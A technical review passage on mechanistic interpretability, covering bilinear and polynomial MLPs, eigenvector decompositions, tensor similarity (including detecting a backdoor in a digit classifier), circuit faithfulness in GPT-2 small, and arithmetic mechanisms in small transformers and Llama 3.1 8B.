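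The neuron that detects "keep … in" has $w = (1, 0)$, which responds to "in", and $v = (0, 1)$, which responds to "keep". Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. When both words are present, the input's squared projections onto the unit eigenvectors are 2 and 0, so the activation is 1. When only one word is present, both squared projections are ½, so the weighted terms cancel and the activation is 0.

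The signs of the eigenvalues also determine how many neurons a quadratic function requires. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons that multiply two different readings with neurons that square a single one. It proves that if $Q$ has $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative eigenvalues, the function requires $n_+ + n_-$ squaring neurons but only $\max(n_+, n_-)$ product neurons, because each product supplies one positive and one negative square. With three positive and two negative eigenvalues, that is five squaring neurons or three product neurons. If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the two counts are equal. In training on quadratic functions of eight inputs, the error of both kinds of layer dropped to rounding level at exactly the predicted widths.

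The same comparison applies to squared-ReLU and ReGLU neurons within any region where the set of active neurons stays fixed. A SwiGLU neuron has no single tensor, because its activation near zero is an infinite series:

$$\text{SiLU}(g)\,u = \tfrac12 gu + \tfrac14 g^2u - \tfrac1{48}g^4u + \dots$$

Each degree has its own tensor, and separate readings can save more units at higher degrees. One unit with separate readings can represent $x_1^{k-1}x_2$, while an exact representation takes $k$ units if each uses the same reading throughout. Two such units can come arbitrarily close, but only with weights that grow without limit. Arefin and colleagues explain how separate readings could help a language model, but they tested only artificial target functions, so they don't establish whether this is why SwiGLU works well.

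These exact counts apply to one output direction, and the problem is much harder for the whole tensor. Finding the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to a given tensor is NP-hard in general, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues examined whether people can make sense of these eigenvectors. They trained a network with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and computed the eigenvectors for each digit's output. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the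 next two detect the bottom of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues tend to match shapes that a 5 doesn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right.

Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks trained from different random starting weights had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

The eigenvectors also showed overfitting. In a network trained without added noise, some of them put large weights on rarely used pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues turned this pattern into a mask that changes only edge pixels. Adding the mask to images made the network misclassify them more often than adding a scrambled mask did. Because they built the mask from the network's weights without running it on any image, this result is good evidence that the network uses what the eigenvectors describe.

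Pearce and colleagues tested a bilinear network on a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The challenge used a classifier that labels an image "true" if it resembles one particular picture of a 1, or the same picture with black and white reversed. They trained a bilinear network on this task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector looked like the hidden picture. A squared projection onto $e$ suits this task because it is large for inputs along both $e$ and $-e$. Earlier solutions required the dataset and a combination of methods, but they applied to the challenge's original network, which the eigenvector method cannot analyze because it is not bilinear.

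Because of this property of squares, one eigenvector can also mix different patterns. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, an eigenvector for the digit 1 represents one slant of the digit in its positive part and another in its negative part. Eigenvectors of the same matrix must also be perpendicular, but there is no reason to expect meaningful features to be.

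### Eigenvectors in language models

*Weight-based Decomposition* also examined a one-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. For the output "swim", compared with other verbs, one positive eigenvector responds to aquatic animals as the subject of a sentence. A negative one responds to water in contexts where nobody swims, such as rain and baths. The top positive eigenvector is less clean, responding both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, where "swim" could be the start of "swimsuit".

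In a deeper model, a middle layer's output feeds other layers, so the unembedding vectors are no longer natural directions to study. Pearce and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders instead. In a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, they found a circuit that reverses sentiment after a negation. One output feature is active on words like "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its largest interactions pair a feature for negation with a feature that promotes negative words, and neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output feature depends on both.

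Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. By the formula for a single neuron, their two terms together are equivalent to one bilinear neuron whose readings have a cosine similarity of about −0.03. The core of the circuit is therefore almost the same as the "keep … in" detector, with "not" and a negative context as the two inputs. These two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, and 0.76 at large activations. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

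They also tested low-rank approximations more broadly, in three models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector predicted an output feature's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only tokens where the feature was active, and the correlations were generally lower on other tokens.

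The results also depend heavily on how long the autoencoder was trained. In one comparison, training it 16 times longer raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, though its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The weights exactly determine the interactions between a given set of features, but the features come from an autoencoder trained on data.

### Path expansion with products

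For a bilinear MLP, write $B(a,b)$ for the vector with entries $\sum_{ij}B_{kij}a_ib_j$, using the symmetric form of the tensor. If two components have written $a$ and $b$ to the residual stream, then

$$\text{MLP}(a+b) = B(a,a) + 2B(a,b) + B(b,b).$$

This extends the expansion of a single neuron's product to the whole layer, and it replaces the additivity that path expansion needs. In a one-layer transformer with fixed attention patterns, a term for the current token and one head relates the current token, an earlier token that the head attends to, and the predicted token. Such a term can raise the logit for "mind" after "keep … in" without raising it after "keep … at", which a single attention head could not do.

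For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a table has $1.25\times10^{14}$ entries per head. That is too many to read, but a single entry is easy to compute, and a smaller vocabulary makes a search practical. *Weight-based Decomposition* searched a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens for pairs that predict a quotation mark. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest entries paired a verb of speech, such as "say" or "shout", with a comma or colon.

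A second bilinear layer takes the products from the first as part of its input. Leaving out attention, two layers with tensors $B_1$ and $B_2$ turn $x$ into

$$x + B_1(x,x) + B_2(x,x) + 2B_2\big(x,B_1(x,x)\big) + B_2\big(B_1(x,x),B_1(x,x)\big).$$

The last term has degree four, so it multiplies four copies of the input. Each layer can double the degree, so $L$ layers can reach degree $2^L$. The number of terms grows even faster, because a new layer pairs every existing term with itself and every other term, turning $n$ terms into $n + n(n+1)/2$.

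| MLP layers | Terms if the MLPs were linear | Terms with bilinear MLPs | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 230 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 359 million | 64 |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 10⁵²⁸ | 4,096 |

These counts treat each MLP as a single unit and leave out attention heads, so a full expansion would have many more terms. Bilinear layers therefore restore exact path expansion, but a deep model would have too many terms to list. The terms are also more complex than the paths in an attention-only model with fixed patterns, which each lead from one token to one logit. A term of degree four is a tree that can start from four different sources, and because it is a product, there is no natural way to divide its value among them.

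Decomposing one layer at a time does not avoid the growth. *Weight-based Decomposition* uses each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before it, which gives a tree whose size is the width of the stream raised to the power of the number of layers. The tree was still manageable for a two-layer digit classifier, because most digits had only one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive branch relies on the digit's sharp strokes, while the negative branch detects vaguer shapes that resemble a 6. The researchers suggest that the network compares the two to tell a real 6 from a lookalike. They consider the full tree unlikely to be useful for realistic models.

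Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, names scale invariance as another advantage. Doubling the input of a bilinear layer multiplies its output by four and leaves its direction unchanged, whereas in InceptionV1 scaling a hidden vector could change the predicted class. With a residual stream, however, the direction generally does change, because doubling $x$ doubles the first term of $x + B(x,x)$ but quadruples the second.

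### Comparing networks without listing their terms

Researchers can compute some properties of a deep polynomial network without expanding it. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) introduce tensor similarity, a cosine similarity between the tensors that describe two entire networks. To make a transformer fully polynomial, they replace each softmax attention pattern with the product of two unnormalized patterns.

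Comparing the weights directly would be misleading, because swapping $w$ and $v$ or reordering the neurons changes the weights but not the function. Comparing outputs avoids this problem but depends on the choice of test inputs. Tensor similarity compares the two networks layer by layer, starting from the input, and keeps only a matrix of similarities between their hidden dimensions. For a bilinear layer, each step takes a few matrix products, without building the full tensor.

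They tested the method on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off. They trained a one-layer classifier of house-number digits to output "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images was still 81%. To measure how visible the change was, they took the average similarity between saved versions on the same side of the attack and subtracted the average similarity across it:

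| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights directly | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors, only the output for "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The tensors revealed the change without any images and showed that it involved the digit 9. The last row shows a larger difference, but obtaining that result requires knowing the trigger. The method also needs a version of the network from before the attack, and it detects a change in the function but not whether the change is malicious.

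For a single layer, a similarity of 1 means the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks, because Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make each layer's tensor symmetric separately to avoid building the full one. For example, one network might compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another computes $x_1x_2$ and then squares it. Both compute $x_1^2x_2^2$, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of zero. A low score can therefore mean two networks compute the same function by different steps. The language model Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used had two attention layers and no MLPs, so it did not test the measure on deep stacks of bilinear MLPs.

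### Performance and training cost

All these methods require bilinear layers, but current large models use SwiGLU. In Shazeer's comparison, the bilinear layer did slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found a similar gap in six-layer models with about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU model needed 6% less training to match the bilinear model's loss. After the same training time, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU, though a more efficient implementation of either layer could change this.

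Riggs's four larger models, each with about 500 million parameters, combined either SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with either softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs counted the batches of text each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. Making both the MLPs and attention bilinear required about 4% more batches, even though bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters. Allowing for these and other differences, Riggs estimates that the fully polynomial design is between 15% worse and 10% better than the standard one.

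In smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small, the polynomial variants did much worse. Riggs thinks this is probably because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size, though it might instead mean that the variants improve with scale.

An alternative to training a new model is to convert an existing one. *Weight-based Decomposition* did this in 2024 with the SwiGLU model TinyLlama-1.1B. The method replaces the SiLU with

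$$\text{Swish}_\beta(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-\beta g}},$$

which is the SiLU when $\beta = 1$ and $g/2$ when $\beta = 0$. Setting $\beta$ to zero therefore turns every neuron into half of a plain product, and fine-tuning lets the weights adjust. Lowering $\beta$ gradually led to the same final loss as setting it to zero at the start.

| Version of TinyLlama | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.559 |
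| Original, fine-tuned on 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear, fine-tuned on 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear, fine-tuned on 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

The bilinear versions have a lower loss than the original only because fine-tuning adapted them to this kind of text. With equal fine-tuning, the bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher than the original's, so the correct token typically got about 14% less probability. With 500 million tokens of fine-tuning, the gap to the fine-tuned original shrank to 0.060. In a later run with 400 million tokens for both versions, Pearce and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.05, which was still shrinking.

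This is little training compared with the three trillion tokens TinyLlama was originally trained on, and it ran on a single graphics card. However, the researchers warn that the conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways. A circuit found in the bilinear version may not exist in the original. These experiments also provide little evidence of how much compute the conversion would take for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

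### Polynomial approximations of existing MLPs

A researcher who wants to leave a model unchanged can instead find the best polynomial approximation to its MLP. A linear surrogate is a polynomial of degree one, usually fitted to recorded activations. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, calculate the best polynomial from the weights, assuming that the inputs are Gaussian with a known mean and covariance. They chose a Gaussian because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two statistics.

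Ordinary least squares gives the best linear map as the covariance between the layer's output and its input, multiplied by the inverse of the input's own covariance. For Gaussian inputs, a result known as Stein's lemma provides the first of these:

$$\text{Cov}\big(\sigma(z_n), x_j\big) = \mathbb E\big[\sigma'(z_n)\big]\,\text{Cov}(z_n, x_j).$$

The input covariance then cancels, and the best linear map for an ungated MLP is $W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\mathbb E[\sigma'(z)]\big)\,W_{\text{in}}$, where $\mathbb E$ denotes an average over inputs. This is the layer's average Jacobian. For a quadratic approximation, Belrose and Rigg treat every product $x_ix_j$ as an additional input and solve the same kind of least-squares problem. The method also covers gated layers.

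A single ReLU neuron shows how well this can work. If its pre-activation follows a standard normal distribution, the best quadratic is

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z^2.$$

The linear part explains 73% of the variance, and the full quadratic explains 97%. But at $z = -4$, where the ReLU outputs zero, the quadratic gives about 1.4. Inputs this far from zero are so rare under a Gaussian that they barely affect the average error.

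Belrose and Rigg applied the method to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. The quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial inputs with the same means and covariances as the digit classes. A quadratic also explains 97% of the variance in a single ReLU neuron's output on Gaussian inputs, so part of this score may come from the choice of inputs rather than from what the network learned.

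A test on real images provides stronger evidence that the linear approximation found directions the original ReLU network depends on. The approximation uses ten of 784 input directions. When Belrose and Rigg removed those ten from every image, the network's accuracy fell to about chance, although people could still read the digits. Removing just four brought it below 50%.

They also tracked how well the approximations fit during training. Between about 500 and 4,000 steps, the linear fit got much worse, while the quadratic fit at first stayed about as good as before. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns mainly quadratic features.

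The size of the calculation limits the method. With 784 pixels there are 307,720 different products of two pixels, and their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries, too many for the memory of one graphics card. Belrose and Rigg therefore solved a simpler version, with standard normal inputs, and used gradient descent to adapt the result to the digit classes. An approximation of degree $n$ for a layer with $k$ inputs and $d$ neurons needs a tensor with $dk^n$ entries. For an MLP in GPT-2 small, that is 1.8 billion entries for a quadratic and 1.4 trillion for a cubic. Belrose and Rigg consider degree two the practical limit for large models, so if the best quadratic is a poor approximation, the method can do little to improve on it.

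Belrose and Rigg leave transformer MLPs to future work. The Gaussian assumption may fit these layers less well than it fits images of digits, because a feature that is usually absent but occasionally strong is not Gaussian. Replacing every MLP in a model with its best quadratic approximation would also again double the polynomial degree at each layer, and it would introduce approximation errors that a network trained with bilinear layers does not have.

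## What circuit studies leave out when MLPs are black boxes

Most circuit studies keep a model's original MLPs instead of approximating or replacing them. Some leave the MLPs running and analyze only the attention heads, while others treat each MLP as a single component, measuring its input and output without explaining its computation. Researchers can measure how much this leaves out in at least three ways: the MLPs' share of the parameters, the performance lost when the MLPs are removed, and the share of the model's behaviour whose mechanism is unexplained. None of these measures can substitute for another. For example, the first MLP in GPT-2 small has only 4% of the parameters, yet removing it makes the model fail at indirect object identification, and the best-known circuit for that task doesn't explain what this MLP does.

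### The share of parameters

In a standard transformer with a residual stream of width $d$, an attention layer's query, key, value and output matrices have $d^2$ weights each, counting all heads together. The MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream, so its two matrices have $4d^2$ weights each. The MLP therefore has $8d^2$ of the block's $12d^2$ weights, which is the two thirds that Elhage and colleagues gave. The same calculation works for gated models:

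| Model | Attention weights per layer | MLP weights per layer | MLP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | $4d^2$ | $2 \times 4d^2 = 8d^2$ | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | $4d^2$ | $3 \times 2.69d^2 = 8.06d^2$ | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $2.5d^2$ | $3 \times 3.5d^2 = 10.5d^2$ | 80.8% |

Gating alone does not raise the MLPs' share of parameters. Llama 2 7B has a residual stream of width 4,096. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) gives its MLP hidden width as 11,008, which is narrow enough to offset the third matrix that gating adds. Llama 3.1 8B has the same stream width but a hidden width of 14,336. Its attention layers are also smaller, because four query heads share each set of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are a quarter of their usual size. With the embedding and unembedding matrices included, these dimensions give 8.03 billion parameters, matching the figure in *From LLM to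 Silicon* (2026), and 70% of them are in the MLPs.

Without studying MLPs, researchers could understand at most the remaining third of a standard block's parameters. Elhage and colleagues thought the true share was "even smaller than 1/3rd" because many attention heads interact with MLPs. A head's matrices act on everything in the residual stream, including what earlier MLPs wrote there. Multiplying those matrices by the embedding matrix gives the head's response to tokens, but interpreting its response to an MLP's output requires knowing what that output represents.

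In GPT-2 small, only the 12 heads in the first layer receive an input that no MLP has changed, and they contain less than 3% of the weights in the model's layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first-layer heads contain 0.6%. The share of weights that can be analyzed while treating the MLPs as black boxes is probably larger, because many later heads also respond to the token embeddings.

Parameter counts are also a poor guide to importance. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that randomly masking 1,000 units in an MLP's gate or up matrix did little damage, while masking a few critical neurons could severely impair a model.

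### Removing the MLPs

Researchers often measure a component's importance by ablating it, which means replacing its output with a fixed value. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts, so it keeps what the prompts have in common and removes only what varies between them.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used mean ablation to study indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The paper measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name.

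Ablating the first MLP reversed the sign of this difference. Ablating any one of the other eleven had little effect, but ablating all eleven together lowered the difference to −1.1, or odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong name. Someone who saw only the single-layer results would have concluded that the later MLPs hardly matter for this task.

One possible reason is that the MLPs compensate for each other. Wang and colleagues saw attention heads do this. When they removed the three heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Balogh's linear surrogates also did much more damage when used together than one at a time.

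The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the text. When Balogh removed the last MLP of GPT-2 small, perplexity rose about four times as much on some tokens as on others. The largest increase, 43.3%, was on tokens such as "the" and "to", after which the next word was comparatively easy to predict. Perplexity for this group was 5.4 before the ablation, so it rose to only about 7.7.

Even a precise ablation result does not identify a mechanism. Removing the first MLP would hurt performance on indirect object identification whether the MLP performs a step specific to that task or converts every token's embedding into a form that later heads need for all kinds of tasks.

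### A faithful circuit with twelve unexplained MLPs

Wang and colleagues explained the task with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice and send their output to a second group, which makes a third group attend less to the repeated name. The third group then attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. To test this account, they mean-ablated all the other heads. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of its original value, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A circuit that preserves performance this way is called faithful.

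All twelve MLPs kept running during this test. The 26 heads have about 5.1 million weights and the MLPs have 56.6 million, so 92% of the layer weights in use belonged to components that the account does not explain. The 87% therefore measures how well the 26 heads perform with every MLP running.

MLPs also contribute to the connections between heads. Wang and colleagues found these connections by path patching, which replaces one head's output with its value from another prompt, but only along chosen paths. They counted a path between two heads as direct if it passed through no other head, even if it passed through MLPs. An arrow between two heads in their diagram can therefore include processing by several MLPs. Their test of whether the last group of heads copies names also depended on the first MLP, because it applied those heads' weights to name vectors taken after that MLP. The name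 was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave the role of MLPs to future work.

Faithfulness scores cannot reveal whether a circuit's MLPs have been explained, because every component left running contributes to the score, whether or not anyone understands it. A circuit that treated the entire model as a single node would be perfectly faithful without explaining anything about how the model works.

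Many later studies subtract a baseline. Arora and colleagues, for example, use

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a performance measure such as the logit difference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with every node outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all nodes ablated. This doesn't solve the problem if the MLPs are not among the nodes, because they then run in all three cases. Suppose a head delivers a number to the final position and an MLP compares it with another number. Ablating the head destroys the behaviour and restoring it brings the behaviour back, so the head alone gets a faithfulness of 100%, although the MLP makes the comparison. (Arora and colleagues avoid this in their neuron circuits by making the MLP's neurons the nodes.)

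Faithfulness is also an unreliable guide to whether a circuit includes all the relevant heads. A smaller circuit, without the heads that serve as backups or that lower the correct name's score, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the smaller circuit and from the full model, the two often behaved very differently. The 26-head circuit matched the model more closely on most of these tests, but for the worst sets of heads they found, its logit difference differed from the model's by up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference.

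### MLPs as single nodes

Automated methods can include MLPs in a circuit, but usually as whole layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that removes unimportant connections from a model. A researcher chooses a task and divides the model into units, such as heads and MLP layers. ACDC then works backwards from the output. For each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt, one that lacks the information needed for the task, and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

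For a task in which GPT-2 small compares two years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. ACDC saves a lot of work, but it only selects connections, and Conmy and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out what each component does. When the component is an MLP, they have to explain a node that contains 3,072 neurons.

Researchers could use neurons as the units instead, but GPT-2 small would then have about 623 million connections between neurons in different layers, and ACDC tests connections one at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) attributes ACDC's focus on whole heads and MLP layers to running time. The paper itself focuses on attention heads because the standard circuits used to evaluate such methods are mostly described at that level. Using these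 circuits as a benchmark therefore encourages researchers to develop new methods that are just as coarse.

The reference circuit for indirect object identification shows how a benchmark can include MLPs whose role is unexplained. Wang and colleagues had not worked out which MLPs mattered, so when Conmy and colleagues turned the result into a list of correct connections, they included every connection between the MLPs and the circuit's heads, the model's input, and its output. A search method gets credit for finding any of these connections, although nobody had established what information they carry.

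*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes ACDC's nodes as attention heads or MLP layers, and says the method rediscovered "complete circuits" for this task and for comparing years. The claim of completeness overstates the result even for the heads, since the main run that Conmy and colleagues present recovered nine of the 26. With a lower threshold, ACDC found more of the known heads but also many that were not in the original circuit.

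### Circuits made mostly of attention heads

Leaving MLPs out can be reasonable if attention heads account for most of a model's performance on a task. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads in a transformer with MLPs can still read the token embeddings and each other's outputs directly. They found interpretable circuits in such models that involve only heads and embeddings. They had first understood induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in models without MLPs, and larger models also contain many of them.

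Some of the same reasons for setting MLPs aside apply to the circuit for indirect object identification. Only attention can move a name from one position to another, so explaining the attention heads explains a necessary part of the task. Adhikari's small attention-only models solved a simplified version of the task, so that version doesn't require an MLP.

The account also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, then repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. Repeating the other name instead did not cause this problem. They note that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their explanation of how the heads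 choose between names.

MLPs do not account for everything a circuit leaves unexplained. Even in an attention-only model, a plausible account of the main heads can miss much of what determines the output. For example, one circuit that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC completes Python documentation in a four-layer model with no MLPs. Earlier researchers had proposed that this circuit consists of a few heads and 37 connections. With only those connections intact, the logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model.

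The case for studying heads alone is therefore strongest for claims about how information moves between positions, and much weaker for tasks such as arithmetic, where the model must also compute something from that information.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They subtracted the total probability of the invalid two-digit numbers from that of the valid ones, and the difference averaged 81.7%.

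They then found a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLPs, 8 to 11. To test it, they gave everything outside the circuit the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, which makes almost any end year valid. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original score. When they gave the altered sentence only to the circuit, the score dropped to −36.6%.

The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the final position. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which years it promoted. The heads promoted the start year, while MLPs 9 and 10 promoted the years after it. MLP 11 promoted roughly the next 50 years, which limits the event's length. The MLPs therefore make the comparison, so an account of the heads alone would omit the main step.

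Path patching also showed that the MLPs affect the output by different routes. The table shows how much performance fell when Hanna and colleagues altered either an MLP's direct contribution to the logits or its effects through later MLPs.

| MLP | Direct contribution altered | Effects through later MLPs altered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 mostly prepares information for later MLPs, while MLP 10 mostly acts on the output. A single ablation score for each layer would not have shown this difference.

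So far, "greater-than" describes only the MLPs' inputs and outputs. To see how the computation works, Hanna and colleagues tested the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 and found that most had almost no effect on the task. No single neuron can make the comparison, because each has one fixed output vector. A neuron's activation can strengthen, weaken or reverse a fixed pattern of effects on the year predictions, but it cannot move the cutoff from 32 to 57.

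Several neurons together can compute a greater-than function. For example, if one neuron promotes all years above 40 and another promotes all years above 60, the model can place the cutoff at either year by activating one or the other. The real neurons have less tidy patterns, but the summed output of the ten most important ones gave a rough greater-than function. With the top 100 or 200, the cutoff was sharper.

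Hanna and colleagues say they cannot conclusively explain how the MLPs compute the comparison. The vectors entering the MLPs were ordered by start year, which looked like a promising explanation, but removing the dimensions that contained this order barely changed performance. They also could not rule out that the MLPs work like a lookup table of memorized years.

The circuit's mistakes suggest that it doesn't implement a general understanding of "greater than". Hanna and colleagues reversed the sentence, giving the year an event ended and having the model predict the year it started. The model used the same circuit and still predicted later years, which were now wrong. A faithfulness score on the original sentences could not have revealed this.

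### Modular addition as numerical integration

Researchers have come closer to a full explanation in much smaller transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With a modulus of 59, for example, 40 + 30 is 11. By 2023 these models had become a standard example of successful interpretability, but their MLPs were still black boxes. Earlier papers described the vectors that enter and leave the MLP. One paper ran the MLP on every possible input, which confirms what it computes but does not explain how.

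Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer model with 512 ReLU neurons and attention fixed so that the heads give equal weight to both numbers. The model represents a number $a$ as a point on a circle at angle $ka$, where $k$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. It uses a few different values of $k$ at once. Attention averages the points for the two inputs $a$ and $b$:

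$$\tfrac12(\cos ka + \cos kb) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac k2(a-b)\big)\,\cos\!\big(\tfrac k2(a+b)\big),$$

and likewise for the sines. The average lies in the direction of half the desired angle, or the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. To produce the answer, the MLP has to double the angle to $k(a+b)$.

Yip and colleagues worked out how it does so from the neurons' weights. Almost every neuron responds mainly to one value of $k$ and has a preferred angle $\phi_i$. Leaving out scale factors, its activation is $\text{ReLU}[\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi_i)]$, and its output weight for a possible answer $c$ is $\cos(kc + 2\phi_i)$. The angle in the output weight is almost exactly twice the angle in the input weight. The preferred angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral that has an exact solution:

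$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve, and its activation and output weight set the rectangle's height. No individual neuron adds numbers, and the method would be hard to guess from individual neurons.

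Across all possible inputs, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on $k$. Yip and colleagues also proved upper bounds of 48% to 70% on this error using only the weights, without running the MLP on each input. Predicting zero would give an error of 100%, so the explanation accounts for a substantial part of the MLP's behaviour. The gap between the proved and measured errors shows that it is still incomplete. For example, the proof doesn't account for the partial cancellation of errors from different neurons.

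Examining the MLP's internals also corrected the earlier account of the whole model. The averaging formula predicts that the correct answer will barely stand out when $k(a-b)$ is $\pi$, because its first factor is then zero. The model's logits fit a formula without this weakness much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 compared with 0.86. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main $k$, which the earlier description of the MLP's input and output did not include. This second response helps the correct answer stand out precisely when the first factor is close to zero.

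They trained 151 models to see how general the mechanism was. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main value of $k$. Among those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the values of $k$ they used. The mechanism is therefore common but not universal, even among models that differ only in their random starting weights and training examples. The clean mathematics also depends on the task's circular structure, and most of what a language model learns lacks that structure.

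### Addition with 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a related mechanism in a full-sized language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month is six months after August, for example, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February. It represents months in a circle but does not find the answer by moving around that circle.

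They located the addition by replacing small parts of the residual stream at the last token with values from other prompts. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the month or the number of months separately, and the answer changed as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, they could no longer change the original month cleanly, but they could change the result. To check that the result was an ordinary sum, they transferred it from a question about months to a plain addition prompt. The model never answered with a month, and in more than 60% of cases it gave the predicted number, sometimes with 100 added.

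Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in that MLP whose output vectors pointed substantially towards the part of the residual stream that held the sum, and found 28 out of 14,336. Zeroing these 28 lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and zeroing every other neuron in the layer left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons have about 0.004% of the model's parameters, a share that greatly understates their importance for this task.

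The neurons fall into groups whose responses repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, a neuron in the period-10 group responds the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24. Each group's output vectors, scaled by the neurons' activations, add up to a vector whose angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by the period. For 18 + 4, the period-10 vector points to 2 and the period-2 vector points to "even". Removing only the two period-2 neurons shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

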